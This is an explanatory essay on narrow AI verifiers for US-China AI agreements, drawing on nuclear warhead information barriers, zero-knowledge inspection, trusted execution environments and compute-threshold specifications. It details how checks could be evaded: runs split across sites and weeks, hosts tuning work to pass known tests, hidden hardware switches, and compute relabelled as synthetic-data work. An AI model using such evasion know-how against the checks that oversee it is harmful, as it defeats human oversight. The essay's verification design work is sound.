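# Single-purpose AI verifiers with restricted outputs: how to build them, what they miss, and whether they stay narrow

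## What a narrow AI verifier is and what its limits are for

An AI verifier is a machine that examines one party's confidential material and reports to another party whether the first is keeping an agreed rule. The material might be the logs of a data centre, the code of a training run, or the weights of a model (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished system). The use of such machines between rival states is so far only a proposal. A narrow AI verifier is one that its designers have deliberately restricted. It answers one fixed question from a short list of possible answers, has no power to act on what it finds, and keeps nothing once the check is over. Both sides can read its code. It is also non-agentic, meaning that it does not choose goals, act on the world or carry plans from one check to the next.

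The host is the party whose facility or data the machine examines, and the inspecting party is the one that wants the answer. Much of the literature, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), calls them the "Prover" and the "Verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. This can be confusing because the "Verifier" in that usage is a government body or other third party, and the machine is only its tool.

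### Why rivals need checking, and why they resist it

Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing, because each does worst if it holds back alone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) draws on the standard result about repeated versions of this prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can last if the states expect to keep dealing with each other and each can detect the other's cheating, since a state can't punish a breach it hasn't noticed. The sooner a state can detect a breach and respond, the less the other gains by cheating.

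How much verification states demand depends on how much an undetected breach would harm them. Governments did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Given how much strategic value AI may have, Harack and colleagues expect that states may want robust checks in any major agreement. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting is no substitute for such checks.

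Access that confirms compliance usually reveals other things as well. Inspectors who come to a military base to look at nuclear weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of someone who enters a data centre to certify how much computing hardware it holds and could find out what security systems the operator has installed. According to an account cited by Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this tradeoff between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is so rare, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adopts their analysis.

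Arms control agreements have failed before because inspections that verify compliance can also be used to spy. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were valuable, but they were also opportunities to spy. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

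The tradeoff becomes more severe as a check reveals more extraneous information. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is at one extreme. Under it, a technical body passes everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, and each government does its own assessment. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the opposite ideal, a process that would show only whether a state is complying. A narrow AI verifier is meant to get close to that ideal.

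The United States and China have no such agreement to verify yet. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) already examines how broad governance goals could become concrete claims that the two countries could check. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, argues that the main obstacles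 to robust nuclear verification were political and expects the same for AI, so good engineering may not be what is missing.

### Sending in a machine and letting out a verdict

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an AI inspector in a short passage of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper mostly about deterrence. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they want a way to distinguish such projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, so that the consumer sites do not become targets. One way is for AIs to analyse code and commands on site and then issue a confidentiality-preserving report or a "simple compliance verdict", potentially revealing only whether the facility is creating new destabilising models. Human inspectors are less suitable, they argue, because a person may pick up or leak information unintentionally. They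 call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

The passage could describe a very narrow instrument or a rather wide one, and which one states would get depends on details that the paper does not supply. A report can include nearly anything, so a person or machine must decide what goes into it, whereas a verdict has room for almost nothing except the answer. "Destabilising" is also not a quantity that a machine can read from a log.

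*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues for machines over human inspectors because people notice all sorts of things around them and can recall them later, while programmers can write code that neither remembers nor transmits anything the job does not require. All parties can also inspect the code "down to the byte" and prove it correct for its purpose, and nobody can offer a comparable guarantee about a human inspector. Harack cites a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic of how parties can inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organisations.

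This argument is strong for ordinary programs but applies only in part to an AI model. The part about forgetting still holds, because the operators can wipe the machine on which the model runs. The part about inspection is much weaker, because both sides could read every number in a large neural network and still be unable to predict how it will classify an unusual log. Some of an AI verifier's guarantees must therefore come from the system around the model, such as limits on what data can reach it and what can get out.

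### A running example: twenty data centres, once a week

Suppose two rival states agree to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. They have 20 declared data centres between them, and an AI verifier checks each one weekly, for a total of 1,040 checks a year. Each state is the host at its own sites and the inspecting party at the other's. The verifier answers the same question every time: in the past week, did this site do work for an undeclared training run above the agreed amount? The answer set, the complete list of outputs the verifier can give, is yes, no and cannot tell. The query budget, the maximum number of questions the parties may put to the verifier in a stated period, is 1,040 a year.

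The numbers are invented, but the rule is close to a reference case that Daley works through for the United States and China. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if both sides expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly; a state that expects a monopoly has little reason to join.

In one possible check, equipment in the data centre spends the week producing cryptographic commitments to the code and data in use. A commitment is a short fingerprint that does not disclose the data, but anyone who later receives the data can recompute the fingerprint and see whether something has changed. The inspecting party gets only the fingerprints.

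At the end of the week, the host must give the real logs and code to the AI verifier. The verifier runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed region of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Before handing anything over, the host requests an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the exact code running on it. Both sides compare the attestation with the specification, the agreed text and code that define a check's inputs, computation and permitted outputs. The AI verifier then recomputes the fingerprints, compares the week's work with the declarations and outputs one of its three answers. Afterwards, the system deletes the data.

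Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, with the checking done in a neutral data centre that both states build and secure. Engineers call the combination of hardware, software and procedure an information barrier. The term comes from nuclear inspection, which has long used instruments with a yes-or-no output.

The example has two weaknesses. Manufacturers designed today's TEEs for commercial use, and Harack warns that it might be foolhardy to rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. The checks also reach only declared sites, so a state could honestly pass every one while running a hidden data centre. Showing what a known facility did is far easier than showing that no other facility exists, so the two states would still need satellites and intelligence services to look for undeclared sites.

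### How a verifier could turn into an authority

The machine could acquire authority in four steps without anyone planning it. Each step already has some support in proposals that people make for sensible reasons.

A verifier's scope would probably widen first through more questions. Once a machine has access to the logs of 20 data centres, asking it another question takes little extra work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification tools and so has an interest in their spread, gives several examples of claims to check: that certain hardware only runs finished models and trains no new ones, that a given model has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Harack counts it as an advantage that a single set of verification tools could show compliance with corporate standards, domestic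 law and international agreements. That is an advantage for a company facing three audits, but a state that agreed to a single question about undeclared training runs may not see it as one. The verifier's question is fixed so that adding a second one requires a second agreement.

Some cases will be unclear and need interpretation. A job may grow past its declared size halfway through, or fit no category that the negotiators thought of. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre, notes that arms inspectors could often ask whether a substance was present, while inspectors of AI may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. Limiting a verifier to a few possible answers does not by itself remove the need for such judgments. A machine that answers only yes or no to "is this dangerous?" still has enormous discretion, and its answers don't reveal how it is used. It has less discretion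 if the question is narrow enough to settle by measurement and it can answer "cannot tell", which refers all other cases to people. Harack and colleagues leave open whether states would accept automated checks alone or would want human judgment, perhaps only when the automated signals are ambiguous.

The third step is for the machine to make recommendations, such as how serious an anomaly looks and which site to visit. In Daley's scheme, a jointly governed secretariat decides on visits by comparing reports with chip inventories and asking for access when the evidence warrants it. If the machine recommended the visits, officials who had never seen the underlying data would have little basis for overruling it. The small answer set does prevent this step, because none of its permitted outputs can express advice. Georgetown Security Studies Review, writing about biological weapons, argues that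 AI should be a support tool in verification and never the main determiner of compliance. That is hard to arrange if the inspecting party receives only a one-word verdict, because the machine then comes close to determining compliance, whatever the treaty calls its role.

The last step is automatic penalties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses hardware that would both verify and enforce an agreement by blocking violations outright. To counter smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working without periodic authorisation. If the weekly verdict were connected to that authorisation, a "yes" would shut down a data centre before any official had looked at the case. Fast punishment deters cheating, but it would punish an innocent host just as quickly. Withholding the power to act means sending the verdict to people and keeping the AI verifier disconnected from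 the chips.

The other two limits, an open specification and deletion, apply at every step. Checking the specification against the attestation each week keeps either side from quietly adding a new question or output. Deleting the logs prevents an inspecting party from storing a year of data from the other state's sites and later using it to answer a new question.

### Three ways to fail

An AI verifier can leak information, answer wrongly, or expand in scope. Leakage is whatever the inspecting party learns about the host's secrets beyond the answer it was entitled to, and engineers express upper limits on it in bits. A wrong answer is either a missed violation, which harms the inspecting party, or a false alarm, which harms the host. Scope expansion is any growth in the verifier's questions, outputs, retained data, users or powers beyond what the parties first agreed. Any of these problems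 can occur without the others. For example, a verifier that leaks nothing and answers correctly every week might, after five years, be answering three extra questions and controlling the chips' licences.

Keeping them separate matters because a limit against one failure can make another worse. Deleting data after each check, for example, makes it harder to detect a forbidden run split into small pieces. If a state that hosts ten of the 20 sites spreads such a run evenly over them for 20 weeks, each check covers only one two-hundredth of it, and the machine has no record linking the 200 modest jobs. This is a serious possibility, since Harack and colleagues assume that training spread over many data centres will work with minimal loss of efficiency. A running total would help to catch the run, but it would require retaining data. Openness can also make cheating easier. Harack notes that a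 host who knows the detailed content of a test can prepare computations that pass it while defying its purpose, and suggests keeping parts of the tests secret, but then the host can no longer read everything the machine will run. Restricting the machine to a small set of answers leaves a falsely accused host with no reasons to rebut.

Daley makes the more general claim that in AI the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. Efforts to limit what a check exposes leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more assurance. At the 20 data centres, the limits that protect the host's secrets could produce a run of "cannot tell" answers. A legislature might then question the value of 1,040 checks a year, and the obvious remedy would be to let the machine inspect and report more.

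## How nuclear inspectors built instruments that answer only yes or no

Nuclear weapons laboratories were working on narrow verifiers decades before anyone proposed one for AI. Under their treaties, the United States and Russia counted missiles, submarines and bombers and attributed an agreed number of warheads to each. As Yan and Glaser (2014) explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a treaty that also limited warheads in storage would need a different method. Inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container held a nuclear weapon without opening it, because the weapon's design is secret.

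Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector outside the container can count how many arrive at each energy. The resulting spectrum depends on the object's isotopes, mass and shape, so it is good evidence that the object is a warhead. But Kütt and Glaser (2019) warn in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that it could also help someone reverse engineer the weapon. MacArthur (2002) writes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object gives a classified result.

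### From filtering the data to showing one bit

Engineers first thought of putting a filter between the detector and the computer that analyses its data, to remove whatever was secret and pass on the rest. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) explains why this failed. The filter reveals too much if it removes little data, but removing a lot makes the inspection unreliable. There may be no good setting in between, because the features of the spectrum that identify a weapon are largely the ones that reveal secrets about it.

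Kryukov and most of the co-authors worked at the Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, and one was from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They describe an alternative in which a machine analyses all the data automatically and shows only a yes or a no. The analysis loses no information, and the people outside receive one bit. Kryukov and the co-authors call the machine a "trusted processor" because both sides must trust it with secret data, though neither can watch it work. It is the kind of information barrier that a narrow AI verifier would need.

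### What the yes refers to

In one of the two methods, the attribute method, the instrument compares a few properties of the object with agreed thresholds. American scientists demonstrated this to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real component of a US nuclear weapon. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) reports that the instrument took about an hour to confirm six attributes. It confirmed that the object contained plutonium, that there was more than 500 grams of it, and that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material. The other three attributes concerned the plutonium's age, its chemical form and the object's symmetry. The thresholds were public, but the instrument did not reveal the measured values.

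Anything that has the right attributes passes an attribute check. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium heavier than 500 grams would pass the three tests just described even if it had never been part of a weapon. The weekly question about the 20 data centres is also an attribute question, because it compares a quantity of computation with an agreed amount. A run that stays just below that amount passes.

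The template method compares the object's radiation signature with one recorded from a reference item, or "golden warhead". Inspectors could obtain the reference item by choosing a weapon at random from deployed missiles, where a state is unlikely to keep fakes. The parties don't have to agree on or disclose the mass of plutonium in a warhead. Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat, though they only work when there are many items of the same type. The stored template is also secret, and the parties have to protect it from theft and tampering between inspections.

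American laboratories built instruments of both kinds. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed one of the earliest, CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), in 1988, and US government exercises in the 1990s used it on warheads and components. Sandia followed with two portable instruments, which Seager (2007) describes in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*. TRADS, from 1999, checks plutonium mass and isotope ratio. One processor handles the classified data and another runs the operator's keypad and display, which shows only yes, no or failure. Seager concedes that the mass threshold may have to be considerably lower than the true mass, which would also let lighter fakes pass.

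TRIS sorts an item's gamma spectrum into just 16 energy bands and compares the result with a stored template. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) calls the small number of bands remarkable, given that the instrument can tell weapon components apart. To prevent anyone from swapping the template, the device signs it with a cryptographic key. The host and the inspecting party each contribute a random number used to generate the key, so neither chooses it alone.

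The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first to pair a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK government says the partners began with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium to avoid spreading weapons knowledge. A second prototype tests whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold.

### Inside the trusted processor

The 2007 design gives the most detailed account of how to keep everything except one bit inside the box. Electronic circuits emit faint signals that vary with the data they handle, both through the air and along the power cable, and an eavesdropper could try to reconstruct the data from them. Jamming those signals with noise would help, but Kryukov and colleagues reject it because an extra transmitter in the room would make people trust the device less. They instead use metal shielding, filters on the cables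 and circuit layouts that emit little. Inspectors must be able to take the housing apart to see the boards, which weakens the shielding, so the design adds conductive gaskets and spring contacts along the joints.

The same joints also have tamper detectors. If someone opens the housing during a measurement, the hardware resets, the memory clears and the measuring equipment loses power. The instrument shown at Los Alamos in 2000 had a cruder version, a watchdog circuit that cut power to the whole system. This erased the detector systems' data, which was held in volatile memory.

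The length of an analysis could also leak information, because some samples take longer than others and an observer who timed them might infer something about the isotopes inside. The processor therefore shows its result after a fixed interval, however quickly it finished. Once the result is ready, the system also destroys the sensitive data held in both the processor and the measuring equipment.

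Most of the remaining choices make the machine easier to inspect. The circuit boards have only two layers, so a person can trace every connection by eye, while the inner layers of an ordinary board would need X-rays. The machine has no operating system, and the laboratory writes all of the software, keeps it as small as possible and documents it fully. The programmers use assembly language, in which each line corresponds to one processor instruction, so inspectors can compare the text they have read with the code that runs. Kryukov and colleagues rule out ready-made single-board computers because they fail several of these requirements.

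The device has two modes. In open mode, staff connect a personal computer, measure reference sources with known properties and look at the intermediate results. In closed mode, which is used for the secret item, the device blocks the link to the computer, and any tamper alarm erases the memory. Every change of mode resets the hardware so that no one can measure a warhead in closed mode and then read out the data in open mode.

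### Hidden switches

Open mode shows that the instrument works on known samples, but the instrument may behave differently on the item being inspected. Kryukov and colleagues use the term "hidden switch" for anything that could selectively change the results. A device with such a switch passes every calibration and then gives a false answer in the inspection. The cheat requires both hardware or software that can alter the result and a secret channel for activating it.

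They think inspectors would inevitably find a switch in fully documented software, which is plausible for a small program in assembly language. They are much less confident about the hardware. A chip's documentation does not show how the silicon is really laid out, and inspectors could not quickly check the layout if it did. In the worst case, ordinary-looking components could together contain a "shadow processor" that monitors the real program and adjusts its output. Buying common parts from several makers on the open market reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The design therefore assumes that a switch may exist and tries to stop anyone from turning it on. The shielding keeps out signals that could activate the switch, and sensors inside the housing wipe the memory if they detect one.

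That only works if the command comes from outside. In a paper for the proceedings of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and colleagues discuss switches that need no command. Temperature or the ageing of a transistor can set off some of them. A manufacturer can also sabotage a chip by changing its dopants, the trace elements that determine how each transistor behaves, and the inspection methods of 2014 could not detect this.

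### One machine, two suspicious parties

The host and the inspecting party both examine the device, but for different reasons. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) defines certification as the procedure by which the host gains confidence that its secrets stay secure, and authentication as the procedure by which the inspecting party gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item.

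These aims conflict most sharply just after a measurement. The inspecting party wants to take the machine apart then, because a hidden switch might have acted only during the inspection. The host has its strongest reason to refuse, because the machine has just held the design of a warhead. The INMM paper says that inspectors would generally not be allowed to re-examine the equipment once it had measured a classified item.

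They also conflict over who should build the machine. Under two earlier treaties, one on intermediate-range missiles and one on strategic arms, inspectors used their own side's equipment. Seager expects future agreements to use the host's equipment instead. In a 2019 Princeton University article, Glaser observes that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever the state likes. If the inspecting party builds the machine, the host has to worry about what the machine might record or transmit.

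Random selection helps with both worries. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the inspecting party supplies *n* copies of an instrument. The host checks all but two, destroying them in the process, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. The chance that a malicious substitution escapes detection is at most 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This assumes that the host can recognise a tampered copy when it takes one apart, and changes to the dopants would undermine that assumption.

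Another American project, between 2005 and 2008, tried commercial parts. Its designers reasoned that companies selling to everyone were unlikely to have sabotaged their products for one arms inspection, especially if the parties bought them blind and picked among them at random. White concludes that using commercial parts made the instrument easier to build but harder to authenticate. It ran a version of Windows XP. Such general-purpose products do far more than the task requires and rarely come with an open design.

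### Hardware simple enough to check

By 2019, after about 30 years of research, Kütt and Glaser judged that no information barrier had satisfied both sides at once. They blamed distrust of the electronics, so they built their prototype on an Apple IIe home computer. Its 6502 processor, from the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit. Its designers could not have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist. The chip is also so slow that extra software would be hard to hide.

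The prototype uses the template method. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes at the rate expected in a real inspection, and sorts them into 12 energy bands. It then adds up the differences between the measured counts *M* and the template *T*:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

An item passes if the total is below a threshold that the parties have negotiated. Kütt and Glaser made a template from a cobalt source, then ran 150 measurements on that source alone and 150 with a little radioactive caesium nearby. The two sets of scores were clearly separate, though the test used small laboratory sources, not weapon components. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, but the computer needed two newly designed cards to connect to the detector, and inspectors would have to check those cards too.

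Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use no processor. They send pulses of neutrons through the object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and neutrons with less energy arrive later, so the arrival times show which energies were absorbed. A circuit of about 500 simple components, such as resistors and capacitors, counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights. Inspectors can X-ray every component or cut it open, and only 15 carry the raw signal.

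In a test, this circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a confidence of six standard deviations. That result uses data from only the two days when the neutron source was stable. The team had no plutonium to test and did not try fakes with an altered shape. The inspector sees counts, not just a yes or no, so a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam hides what the counts would otherwise reveal. Changing what the circuit tests for means adjusting it by hand, whereas a programmable barrier needs only new software.

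An AI verifier could use the same shielding, fixed delay and two modes as these instruments, but it could not run on 1970s chips as they do. A model that reads a week of data-centre logs needs modern chips, and Kowitt and colleagues say that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared logic even in chips with only millions of transistors.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

MacArthur says that the best way to protect data is never to acquire it. In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to inspect warheads without acquiring the data that needs protection. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

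The INMM paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob randomly chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If Alice is honest, he always finds 100 in both, so he learns nothing about the number in the cups. If the cups differ, Alice could fill each bucket to bring a particular cup to 100, but Bob has a 50% chance of pairing them the other way and exposing her. If she tries this in each of five rounds, she has about a 97% chance of being caught.

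Warhead inspectors can use neutron detectors made of tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. The host first exposes the detectors in private, giving each one the complement of the image a genuine warhead would cast. The inspector then chooses at random which detectors go behind the reference warhead and which go behind the items under inspection. Neutrons pass through the objects and add bubbles to those already in the detectors. If an item matches the reference, every detector ends up with about the same total, as it would if nothing had stood in the beam.

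Random fluctuations in the neutron counts could carry information, but the private exposure is random in the same way. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the final numbers vary around the agreed total exactly as they would with an empty beam. The inspector could have generated such numbers without measuring anything. The detectors have no electronics that could hide a switch, and both sides may examine them afterwards because they then contain no secret information. This removes the dispute over the machine after a measurement, provided that the host was honest.

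Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They arranged aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, with seven detectors behind them. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the counts were consistent with noise (*P* = 0.47). Reversing the pattern, adding a steel cube or removing one produced deviations that chance could not plausibly explain. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect (*P* = 0.013), as an honest item would deviate at least that much about once in 77 tests. Detecting such a subtle fake reliably would require repeated testing or a stricter criterion. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy.

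The same paper calculates the chance that a host using the best cheating strategy escapes detection. In its example, the host has one genuine reference and nine fakes, and prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes. The inspector's random choice matches them all correctly one time in ten. Otherwise at least one item faces the wrong detectors. If the test misses such a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and further rounds lower it.

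The secrecy depends on the host making no mistakes. If the host prepares a detector incorrectly, the final count contains an image of the object. This punishes a host who cheats, but it could also expose the object's design if an honest host mixes up two tubes. The INMM paper suggests some fail-safe might be necessary.

### Demonstrated, but not used under a treaty

No information barrier appears to have been used to check a warhead under a treaty in force. Kowitt and colleagues write that no country has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. The closest thing to routine use is domestic, at the Pantex plant, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Since 1994 the plant has used a predecessor of TRIS to confirm the identity of plutonium components in containers.

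These instruments have seldom had a treaty to serve, so the distrust of hardware and software that Kütt and Glaser cite can't be the only reason that no treaty has used them. American and Russian laboratories developed attribute measurements partly for a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia, where the two governments wanted to show that the material came from weapons. Russia then decided to store only plutonium already converted into unclassified forms. The conversion left no secret shape to protect, but it also made it impossible to verify that the plutonium had come from warheads, and the measurements never took place. A Russian-built instrument with an information barrier was ready for demonstration in 2009, seven years after the end of the initiative that prompted it.

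Inspectors under the strategic arms treaties used radiation detectors to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear, and never to measure a warhead, according to *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance* (Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, 2020). Such readings contain no weapon design information, so the detectors needed no information barrier. Even so, Russian specialists spent 30 days inspecting the new detectors Sandia built for New START before approval, according to Sandia Lab News. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026.

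## Fixing the question: from a treaty rule to a signed specification

The attribute instruments for warheads could output a yes or no because scientists had already replaced the question of whether an object was a weapon with a few measurements. An agreement on AI needs the same kind of replacement. Its negotiators may worry about systems that could help build weapons or escape human control, but they have to choose something a machine can measure and set a threshold for it. They also have to list the records that count as evidence and decide what the machine should output when some are missing.

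### Writing a rule that a machine can decide

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual proxy for how capable the model might be. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two ways to estimate it. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of that speed in use and the running time. The other method uses the model's design and training data. For the most common design, a rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. More complicated designs make the estimate harder.

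The EU's AI Act uses such a stand-in. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, but a provider may contest the resulting classification with evidence about what the model can do (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A narrow verifier could calculate whether training exceeded the threshold, but it should leave any challenge to officials, because deciding one requires judging the model's capabilities.

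Suppose the two states in the running example also settle on $10^{25}$ FLOP, and one of their 20 sites has 20,000 chips with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second each. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the site's output in a week is

$$20{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4\times604{,}800\ \text{seconds}\approx4.8\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A forbidden run that occupied the whole site would therefore pass the limit in a little over two weeks.

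The specification must also define which records are used as inputs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme in which the host commits to the evidence with signed hashes, the same kind of fingerprint as in the running example. The inspecting party can later demand that the host put a random selection of the evidence into a secure evaluation environment, which issues a disclosure in a format the parties agreed beforehand. If the specification defines the inputs as the records that match those hashes, the host can't decide afterwards which records to show.

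Some records will go missing, through accident or otherwise. Let $U$ be the undeclared training compute that the records show, $M$ the most that the chips could have done during the periods without valid records, and $T$ the threshold for one check. The three answers then follow mechanically:

$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } U>T\\ \text{no} & \text{if } U+M\le T\\ \text{cannot tell} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

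This rule doesn't require anyone to establish why records are missing. A host can't turn a "yes" into a "no" by losing logs, and a broken sensor doesn't get an honest host accused. $M$ has to be calculated as if the chips ran at top speed, since nobody knows what they were doing. Even at that speed, the site would need 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. With that threshold, the verifier could be missing most of a week's records and still correctly output "no", which suggests a problem with the threshold.

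### Two gaps in the wording

The weekly question was whether the site did work for an undeclared training run above the agreed amount of compute. That amount applies to a whole run, but each check covers only one site for one week. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP per check would therefore miss a run that a state had split into 200 small jobs across ten sites and 20 weeks.

The negotiators could lower the threshold to a two-hundredth of the agreed amount, or $5\times10^{22}$ FLOP. That is about 1% of the site's normal weekly output, so states would have to declare many ordinary experiments. The rule for missing records would also become very sensitive, since a 42-minute gap across the site would be enough to produce "cannot tell". And a state could still split its run more finely. A reader of Naci's online post about the same system suspected that such a scheme would have to either forbid training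 across several data centres or monitor every site in the run and match hashes of the data passing between them. Either option changes the treaty rule, so the engineers can't choose between them on their own.

The word "training" leaves a second gap. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as the main training run. Synthetic data is material that one model produces to train another. A site that generates it is running a finished model, and its logs may look much like those of a chatbot service. Whether this was "work for a training run" depends on whether someone later trains a model on the text, perhaps at another site and after the week is over.

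If the specification leaves this work out, a state can move much of its computation into it, but including it means the verifier has to infer a job's purpose from records that may not show one. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem on a larger scale, because a model may use much of the computation to generate attempts at a task before it learns from them. The specification could instead count all text that a site generates and stores in bulk, whatever its purpose. A machine can observe this, though the rule would also cover some innocent customers.

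### Ordinary code or a language model

With definitions like these, a large part of the check is addition and comparison. An ordinary program can do this with the same result every time, and it can be short enough for both sides to read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to test AI models, running benchmarks inside a TEE so that a model's provider and an auditor who distrust each other can both rely on the result. Its prototype tests Llama 3.1 rather than relying on it for a ruling.

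Code does worse when the records are messy. A job might be labelled "eval_sweep_7" in the log, and the only way to find out whether it trains a model may be to read the software it ran. Programmers can write rules that recognise common training software, but a host can write its own training software. A language model can interpret unfamiliar software, but its rulings are harder to predict.

A language model could sort the jobs into training and everything else, and ordinary code could then add up the computation, apply the threshold and emit one of the three answers. A single misclassified job would usually change the total only a little, but a very large one could change the verdict, so the parties would want to know how often the model misclassifies large jobs.

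### Trusted Capable Model Environments

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, make the general case for letting a model decide. The authors, from Google and Google DeepMind, begin with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Cryptographers have protocols for this. In a Trusted Capable Model Environment (TCME), the millionaires would instead give both figures to a machine-learning model after agreeing on four things:

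- the model, for example Google's open model Gemma;
- the prompt, which tells it to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
- the input limits, here two 32-bit integers;
- the output limits, here the words "first" and "second" and nothing else.

More generally, several parties hold private data $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and want the correct value of an agreed function, $y=F(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, without anyone learning anything else about the others' data. The model's competence is supposed to make the value correct, and the environment around the model is supposed to keep the rest of the data private.

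Shumailov and colleagues require three properties. The model must be stateless, retaining nothing from the data it handles. Information flow must be explicitly controlled, with the routes in and out fixed in advance and users able to verify that the right model, prompt and limits are in force. The model must also be trustworthy, capable enough for the task, and behave as the parties expect. In early 2025 they considered all three only partly achievable. They illustrate the ideal with a thought experiment that resembles warhead inspection. The model is a piece of hardware that the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. It sits in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and it can output only a number from 1 to 10.

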